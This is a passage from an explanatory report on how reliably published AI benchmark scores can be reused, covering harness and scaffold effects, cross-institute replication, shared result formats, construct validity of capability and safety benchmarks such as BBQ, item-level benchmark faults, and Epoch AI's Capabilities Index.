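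That spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with a single implementation varied about as much. By the same formula, a score of 77 per cent on 198 items has a standard error of three percentage points, so the test is too small to rule out a harness effect of a few points. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs, so a reuser who takes a published score on that benchmark at face value will probably make only a small error.

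Re-tests of other published scores also agree fairly well with the originals on average, with some large exceptions. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared 18 published results with its own re-tests and found a median difference of about two points. But two coding scores differed by roughly 13 points because the original evaluators had generated or post-processed the answers differently. In *Made in Hungary* (2026), two small models with nearly equal reported averages (45.3 and 45.4) were 15.76 points apart under a corrected protocol.

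Mistakes in reading the answer can be worse than that. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a four-option test on which four of five models scored below 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The models had mostly answered correctly, but the evaluation software had misread their answers. Rereading the same outputs with better rules restored nearly all the lost points.

The scoring method from the LLaMA case still affects scores where evaluators use it. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 harness settings, varying the option order, prompt format and scoring method. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31 to 89 per cent, depending on the setting. The scoring method had the largest effect on average, although evaluators often don't report it. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters changed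 which of the two leading models came first, whatever order the options were in.

The two settings that compared probabilities produced the lowest scores, so the range would be smaller for anyone who excluded them as unfair to chat models. Parupudi tested no leading commercial models and did not separate wrong answers from answers the software could not read. The 58-point range is therefore a reason for caution about open models' scores on multiple-choice tests, but it is little help in estimating how far off a leading model's published score might be.

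Agents' scores depend much more on the scaffold, the software around the model. In Epoch AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, according to The Decoder. At scores around 65 per cent, the difference between two independent results on 500 items has a standard error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from a harder coding test, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's own, Claude Code.

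By contrast, Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models through three open-source scaffolds and found that success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Their sample had only 50 tasks, too few to measure small differences in success. Still, the effect of a scaffold varies with the model and the test, so analysts can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

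Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI re-tested the most important models, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only results from the new version by default. Unlike a government statistician, an AI evaluator can often repeat a measurement under the new rules.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA Diamond questions to several open models through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others refused requests because of heavy traffic. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. The software a tester uses to run a model locally can also matter. Masoudian and colleagues ran three very small models in five such programs, with all randomness removed.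 One program reproduced the reference scores exactly, but another shifted Llama 3.2 1B by 5.5 points on average, partly because it uses a converted copy of the model.

### Three government institutes and one maths test

Expert testers working together can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five points.

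The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to output parsing, which extracts the final answer from the model's text, and to token limits, which can cut off the text before the model answers. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. About six in ten of Singapore's original errors therefore came from the test rather than the model. An outsider with only the three original scores could not have identified these faults.

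On the SQuAD 2.0 reading test, the British team got 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. This gap came from elicitation, not a bug. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. The institutes discussed the trade-offs, reported a range of results, and suggested registering methods in advance. They have continued the joint tests, and the network, now called the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a later one on agents in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

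The exercise prompted a pre-registered study in 2026, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Its author, who comes from medicine, thought that three laboratories getting different results from the same blood sample would cause a crisis, and was surprised that AI researchers hardly reacted to the equivalent in their own field. Five leading models averaged 85.4 per cent on MMLU questions with answer options and 76.2 per cent without them. A bug in the software that extracted the answers also created a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. Because the scores looked normal, only a manual check of the raw responses caught the bug.

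### A shared format for evaluation results

Most reusers learn of such problems by luck, if at all, because the details are scattered across papers, blog posts and code repositories. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for evaluation results and a public database to hold them. Each record has five blocks of metadata, meaning information about the result:

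1. Source: who produced the result, whether they also developed the model, and whether the record comes from a document or directly from a run.
2. Model: which model it was, and whether the evaluator used a hosted service or ran it locally.
3. Configuration: settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
4. Results: the score, the metric, whether higher is better, and any estimate of uncertainty.
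5. Items: optionally, the prompt, output and score for each item.

Few published results come with all of this. Requiring complete records would exclude most existing results, so the database requires very little and leaves unknown settings blank instead of filling in a likely default.

It also keeps results that contradict each other. Both LLaMA 65B scores are valid records, each with its own identifier and harness name. If someone added another MMLU score for the model without naming the harness, the checking software would accept it with a warning, and a reuser who needed to know the harness could filter it out. The maintainers do not decide which of two sound runs is correct. They can mark a faulty record as retracted or superseded, but they don't delete it, so others can still repeat any analysis that used it.

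By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results under 22,235 model names and 2,273 benchmark names, from 31 reporting formats. There are fewer distinct models than model names, since the project's own list of the most tested models includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, once with hyphens and once without. *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, by IBM Research, one of the participating laboratories, says that producing the results again could cost from about $4,000 to $370,000, not counting the extra cost of agents and repeated runs.

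Batzner and colleagues tested what the records are good for in several case studies, including one on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. Perplexity is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss over the text and N is the number of tokens in some programs and the number of words in others. Llama 2 7B gets 5.47 when N counts tokens and 8.79 when it counts words, with exactly the same predictions. Converting between the two scores requires the number of tokens per word, which these figures imply is about 1.28 for Llama 2 7B. For OPT 6.7B it is about 1.05, so a single conversion factor would not work for both models.

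Another study compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. With Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 per cent. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2 per cent and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 per cent. Someone reusing these scores without a record of the scaffold could conclude that either model is better.

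The most thorough case study re-ran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks, which made 42 comparisons, and checked them item by item against Stanford's official records. In 39 of the 42 the items could be matched, and IBM Research describes the overall agreement as good. The exceptions are instructive:

- On a test of matching product descriptions, the official and new runs each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, yet not one item was the same. A newer version of a common data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same recipe and the same random seed selected different products. Anyone who matched the runs by number would have compared answers to different questions.
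- On a reasoning test, one model's official outputs were all empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each output started with a line break, which the software treated as the signal to stop.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the scores agreed, which is roughly what one would expect when a model picks its words partly at random.

### How often the context is missing

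Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool on this database that standardises model and benchmark names and flags missing information. They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one item from a short list of details needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the list contains only temperature and maximum answer length. For agents, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the run limits, and the evaluation plan and run limits were always missing.

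Developers' own results had the least context. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. A setting missing from the database may still have been published, perhaps in an appendix that the import software could not read, but anyone working from the database will not have it.

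A second score can help reveal problems, as it did for LLaMA 65B, but usually there isn't one. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. They also found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise on small benchmarks. The 181 groups are also not a random sample, so the finding doesn't mean that half of all published scores would fail a re-test.

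### What pooling scores requires

Anyone pooling scores from different sources needs the items, prompt, answer extraction, scoring rule and metric to match, and for agents the scaffold and token limits as well. Where they don't match, correcting the scores requires many models tested both ways and evidence that they all shift by a similar amount. A correction based on one model can be badly wrong. Falcon 40B scored 4.4 points lower on EleutherAI's harness than on HELM, but adding 4.4 to LLaMA 65B's EleutherAI score of 48.8 gives 53.2, which is still more than ten points below its HELM score.

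How closely the conditions have to match depends on the question. If typical differences are around two points, as in *dQwen3.5*, pooled scores can show that a model at 90 per cent is ahead of one at 60, but they can't rank two models at 71 and 73. The same problem affects capability indices, which combine scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

A shared format shows a reuser which records match and which lack the information needed to check. It cannot supply a setting that the evaluator never recorded or published. In the case of the empty outputs, the format made the odd zeros visible, but the explanation came from HELM's stored files, and HELM's source code suggested that the official run had used a different hosting service. Stanford had kept the files and code public. If a score appears only in a company's blog post, there may be nothing else to consult, and the reuser has to ask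 the company or rerun the test.

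## Fifty-six benchmarks tested for whether they measure what their names say

Even when two scores come from the same harness, prompt and scoring rule, anyone reusing them still has to know what they measure. Most people rely on the label: if a benchmark's makers present it as a test of reasoning, people record its scores under "reasoning". In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and ten colleagues examined such labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen cover four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 cover seven safety constructs: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, safety detection (recognising toxic or dangerous text), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

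Benchmark makers often describe their constructs loosely, so Desai and colleagues had to decide how to group the benchmarks. SG-Bench refers to "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis to a "content safety dataset", and Desai and colleagues classified both as safety detection. They used HELM's categories where they could for benchmarks that HELM already includes.

### How to test a label

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the underlying method in 1959. Tests of the same construct should agree, which is called convergent validity. Two sound arithmetic tests, for example, should rank a class of pupils in roughly the same order. Tests of different constructs should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. An arithmetic test that agrees as closely with a vocabulary test as with another arithmetic test is a poor guide to arithmetic in particular. Campbell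 and Fiske also looked for tests that agree only because they share a testing method, as two multiple-choice papers might.

A psychologist would normally compare a new test with an older one that others have already validated. Hardly any AI benchmark has that kind of history, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is

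ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come first to fifth on one benchmark, and the same models come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on another. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Their other comparison uses the result on every item. In the simplest form of item response theory, a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues first estimated one shared ability per model, then a separate ability for each benchmark. Each time, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them. They graded the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than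 a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If separate abilities barely improve the predictions, the two benchmarks behave like one longer test.

Eight benchmarks were excluded before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the middle-ranked one. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from HELM's, apparently because of answer formats. In one of these, a set of simple reasoning puzzles called bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. That left 48 benchmarks for the rank correlations, and 37 of those had the right-or-wrong results needed for the other comparison.

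### Safety tests disagree and capability tests don't separate

The average correlation between benchmarks that share a construct was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that did well on one refusal test could easily do badly on another. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

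| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same construct | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same construct | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The reasoning benchmarks differ more from each other than from the knowledge benchmarks. The rankings are consistent with this. Apart from summarisation, which was distinct, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated equally well on average whether or not they shared a construct. Similarly, a factor analysis of published scores for 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across ten popular benchmarks.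 Anyone who reuses a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score as separate pieces of evidence is probably counting much of the same evidence twice.

Refusal and over-refusal tests do measure different things, as the makers of over-refusal tests intended. Their average correlation was −0.42, so models that turn down more harmful requests also tend to turn down more harmless ones. Some of the large gap in the table may come from the method, because a single ability that helps on both tests cannot explain a negative correlation between them.

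Benchmarks of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was only 0.04, too small to discredit any single benchmark. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, is a clearer example of how a label can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Anyone who reused the score as a measure of what the model knows would misread the refusals as a lack of knowledge.

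Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covered eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. A single "safety" ability explained 47 per cent of the differences between models, and three abilities explained 77 per cent. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so someone reusing the results could probably treat them as versions of the same measure. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal, but it grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat TruthfulQA as a safety test, while Desai and colleagues followed HELM and filed it under knowledge.

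Another refusal test, AdvBench, grouped with a health benchmark in a factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scoring relies on matching strings of text in the reply. The factor may therefore partly reflect how they are scored, the method effect Campbell and Fiske worried about.

### How much agreement comes from a shared format

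Desai and colleagues looked for the same effect among bias benchmarks. Scores on BBQ's gender questions agreed far better with scores on its race questions than with scores on the gender questions in other benchmarks. The reverse would be expected if "gender bias" were one construct and "racial bias" another. Across the bias benchmarks, scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the same-group correlations can't have averaged more than 0.28.

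They then tried to predict how well pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks agree from whether the two share a construct and whether they share a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a stored answer, and free text graded by another language model (a judge model). A shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for a shared construct. When they distinguished only between judge models and everything else, the coefficients were 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared construct.

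The last pair of numbers is striking but weak evidence. Among these benchmarks, only the refusal tests use a judge model, and all but one of them do, so the effect of using a judge model is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests, but one benchmark is little evidence for a general rule. The comparison of gender and race scores is more convincing because format and subject vary separately there.

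### A bias test that tracks reasoning

According to *BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, contains 58,492 examples, written from templates that are each based on a documented stereotype. Every question has three possible answers: one that fits the stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". In the ambiguous questions the text does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct; in the others, it does. Desai and colleagues give an ambiguous example in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the question is who is strong. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the text doesn't give the answer.

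BBQ produces both an accuracy and a bias score. As *PakBBQ* (2025) describes it, the bias score uses only the answers other than "unknown". If a model gives n such answers and k of them fit the stereotype, the score is 2k/n − 1, which ranges from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer fits it. For ambiguous questions, the evaluator multiplies this score by the share of questions the model got wrong.

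Accuracy and the bias score can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 ambiguous questions right, and all ten of its errors fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Model B gets only 80 right, but half of its 20 errors fit the stereotype and half go against it, so its bias score is 0.20 × 0 = 0. If accuracy is used to measure bias, A looks less biased than B, even though its bias score is higher.

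Companies and researchers usually report the accuracy. Desai and colleagues tested whether it belongs with bias. They took its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks, ignoring the signs of the correlations. The accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks, by 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The difference was 0.12 among models released before October 2024 and 0.18 among later ones. The same procedure kept OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, firmly under its own label, so it does not reclassify every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark.

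A difference of 0.15 is not very large, and it depends partly on which other bias benchmarks BBQ is compared with. Those benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any test might correlate better with something else. A plausible reason for the result, however, is that Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both BBQ's ambiguous questions and those whose text contains the answer, and the latter resemble an ordinary reading test. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on compliance risks in model training, interprets accuracy on these questions as a sign of "stronger reasoning ability".

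Someone who ranks companies by BBQ accuracy will partly rank them by how well their models reason. Someone who plots it over time may report that bias is falling when the models have instead become better at reading. Worst of all, a study of whether more capable models are less biased would find that they are, because BBQ accuracy itself partly measures capability. Desai and colleagues list eleven commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three reported results on any of the bias benchmarks the paper examines. All three used BBQ accuracy, and two of them reported no other bias test. Anthropic lists BBQ under "Bias evaluations" in one of its system cards, and someone reusing the score would naturally copy that heading.

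Switching to the bias score is of limited help because, on ambiguous questions, its magnitude can't exceed the error rate. A model with 99 per cent accuracy must therefore score between −0.01 and 0.01, even if all its errors fit a stereotype. Papers also report the score on different scales. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses a range of −100 to 100, on which PakBBQ's 0.05 would be 5. To find out whether a model's errors tend to fit stereotypes or go against them, anyone reusing the results needs the counts of each kind of answer.

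BBQ accuracy does support one modest conclusion, that a model which gets 99 per cent of the ambiguous questions right rarely gives stereotyped answers to questions of this kind. This is close to BBQ's intended purpose, since every question includes a correct option to see when a model's biases override it. Reusers go wrong when they treat the gap between 93 and 97 per cent as a difference in bias.

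### What a correlation can't settle

Desai and colleagues do not treat a low correlation as proof of a bad benchmark. Scores on two refusal tests might differ because one test uses requests for help with obvious crimes and the other uses requests for borderline medical advice, and both can be reasonable definitions of what a safe model should refuse. Some good measures also combine things that need not go together, such as the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five separate signs. But someone reusing published scores still can't pool two such tests as if they were interchangeable, even when the differences between them are legitimate.

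High correlations are also ambiguous. Among children aged four to fourteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but height is not a measure of vocabulary. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's scale can affect its scores considerably without being a capability itself. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general advantage from their correlations, though they suggest a way to do so. Reasoning and knowledge may therefore be distinct abilities that happen to improve together. Similarly, BBQ accuracy may track general ability more than reasoning in particular, but either would be a problem for someone who wants to measure bias.

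The 53 models range from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, so today's strongest models are missing. The results do not seem to depend on old models, since the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the rest.

### What benchmark makers check

Readers could more easily tell a faulty test from an unusual definition if benchmark makers defined their constructs and defended their choices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. The study began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mention benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduce a new or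 substantially changed benchmark.

One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's construct, items, scoring and evidence. A second reviewer did the same for 46 papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate, averaging 0.52 where 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024.

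Of the 445 papers, 78 per cent define what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested. About 53 per cent offer some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct. Only 16 per cent use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Researchers who reuse the results can partly make up for missing uncertainty estimates by using the number of items to calculate a rough standard error, but they can't supply a definition that the benchmark's makers never wrote.

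Benchmark makers often reuse data too. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks took at least some data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2 per cent drew on human exams and other existing sources. (A later passage in the paper gives 38.2 per cent for benchmarks and exams together, which contradicts the first figure.) For 7.7 per cent, another benchmark was the only source. Items chosen for one purpose may not suit another. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark made of AIME questions therefore does not show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

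### Faults that only item-level results reveal

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced errors in GSM8K, a school maths test, and in other sources into later benchmarks, whose makers had copied the answers without correcting them. To find such errors, Land and Bikel compared how 114 models answered 20,986 items. They fitted two curves to each item, one assuming that the strongest models always match the official answer and one assuming that they never do. If the second curve fits better, the official answer is suspect. In one flagged item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

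GPT-5.4 judged 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items to have wrong labels, drawing on assessments from several strong models. The figure therefore reflects agreement between strong models more than a check by human experts, although Land and Bikel did read flagged items themselves. They also found that Skywork-Reward V2, which developers use to grade other models' answers, matched 78 per cent of the detected wrong labels, while similar models matched 38 per cent. It may have seen the benchmarks in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. In either case, its high overall score came partly from repeating the benchmarks' labelling errors.

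None of this is visible in an average, so Hang Jiang, Susu Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should routinely publish the result on every item. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Part of it is HELM's published results in a new format, so anyone using that part is analysing data that other people collected to compare models. If HELM correctly recorded which models passed which items, its records are still good evidence on whether an item is faulty, even if the item is a poor test of reasoning. The suspicion about BBQ also came from re-analysing HELM scores. In an earlier study, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that BBQ was more closely associated with reasoning than with bias.

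The simplest check on an item is its discrimination, the correlation between passing that item and scoring well on all the others. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows mathematically that if a single ability drives all the answers, no item should correlate negatively with the rest, so one that does is probably faulty. Jiang and colleagues applied the check to 567 items from MMLU, using 66 models from before November 2023. One item had an excellent discrimination of 0.84. On others, models that did well overall did worse than weaker ones. On 144 items, the average score was below 20 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and the average discrimination of these items was about zero. Wrong official answers could produce this pattern, but so could questions that lead every model to the same mistake.

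Items in MMLU-Pro, an expert-reviewed successor to MMLU, distinguished better between stronger and weaker models at every level of difficulty. The comparison is less secure because different models took the two tests. MMLU-Pro was also getting easy. Of the 978 items on which the 72 newer models differed, 373 had average scores of 80 per cent or more.

Item-level results can also show what a test measures instead of its intended construct. One part of bAbI is meant to test deduction. For example, it states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped items that the same models tended to pass, and found that the groups followed the answer word rather than the logic. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently favour certain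 animals, perhaps because people are more often afraid of wolves, and so get items with those answers right without much deduction. This fault differs from the impossible single-word answers that Desai and colleagues found elsewhere in the benchmark.

A person has to interpret these statistics. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that an item is only bad relative to some model of the test, and that many of the usual measures work well only when their assumptions hold. For example, in a suite that mixes refusal with over-refusal, good items will correlate negatively. Models also share training data and ancestors, so 72 models provide less independent evidence than 72 pupils would. However, Jiang and colleagues found that excluding any one developer's models hardly changed their estimates.

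The main objection to releasing results item by item is that the questions may leak into training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest holding back some items, admitting only registered researchers or delaying publication, but they acknowledge that it is not yet clear how well these safeguards work. They also expect extra work for evaluators, mostly in converting and checking files, since the responses already exist once a test has run. Without shared records, researchers have to collect their own, which took Desai and colleagues about 1,050 hours of processing on H200 chips. They have since released the data, so the maker of a new bias test can run it on some of the same models and check, with fairly little computation, whether its scores track those of other bias tests or, like BBQ accuracy, those of reasoning tests.

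## Trends and indices built from published scores

Most benchmarks stop separating the best models within a year or two, because those models soon get nearly everything right. Anyone who wants to track AI progress for longer has to combine results from many benchmarks, and most of those results come from tests other people ran. The best-known attempt is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper and employs two of its five authors, although Epoch AI describes the index in its *Overview* as an independent product.

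### Models and benchmarks on one scale

The index gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, measured in the same units. A third number, the slope α, describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. The formula is the one from item response theory, with a slope added and a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

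A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08.

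The formula can be rearranged to convert a score p into a distance: C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. These distances can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In the invented table below, models A and B have no benchmark in common, but model K has scores on both of theirs, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
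| A | 60% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 40% |
| K | 80% | 50% |

K scored 80 per cent on X, which puts it 13.9 points above X's difficulty. It scored 50 per cent on Y, which puts it level with Y's difficulty, so Y is 13.9 points harder than X. A is 4.1 points above X. B is 4.1 points below Y, so it is 9.8 points above X. B therefore leads A by almost 6 points, despite its lower score. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 73 per cent for B on X and about 27 per cent for A on Y.

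The comparison depends on K. If someone using a different harness had scored K at 60 per cent on Y instead of 50, Y would look easier and B's lead would shrink to under 2 points, even though the results of A and B had not changed.

Many models in the real index are in K's position. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used software to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the published scores. This fit does not use release dates or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), so the method does not build in the upward trend that appears when capability is plotted against time.

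Epoch AI sets the arbitrary scale of the ECI by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version of the method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents this version as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The published interval for each model now covers the middle 90 per cent of its plausible values.

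Under the formula, a model that always scores 100 per cent would need infinite capability, so Epoch AI treats anything above 99.9 per cent as 99.9. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9 per cent taken alone puts a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Lowering the ceiling to 99 per cent would reduce that to 46 points. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to this sensitivity to the ceiling. Epoch AI admits a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, which guarantees some informative results, but it also keeps the model's near-perfect scores.

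### Epoch's own tests and other people's

The index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs several of them itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics tests MATH Level 5, a mock AIME competition and FrontierMath. Epoch AI uses consistent settings for these runs and publishes the logs of most of them. It takes other scores from public leaderboards and, for some older benchmarks, from developers' model cards and technical reports. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside evaluations generally do not use the same scaffold for every model.

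Epoch AI vouches for the accuracy of its own results only. For other scores, it records the source and relies on the benchmark's creators to have verified them. These scores can differ widely from Epoch AI's own. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55 per cent. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings, but could not identify them because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature. The gap seems to be an exception, since developers' scores on this benchmark usually match independent ones, but Epoch AI could discover it only by running the test.

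The main justification for combining scores into one number is that benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79), much as Desai and colleagues found for reasoning and knowledge. A single capability number also predicts most scores fairly well, though it does worse where companies specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

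The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking, and Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The grouping of questions into benchmarks also affects it, because the method uses each benchmark's average score and not the results on individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much, with no new answers from any model.

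### How much the readings can support

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

The new method also let Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These estimates account for noise in the benchmark results, but they are based on the assumptions that a single number describes each model and that the pool of scores is fair. They are therefore probably too confident as statements about general ability.

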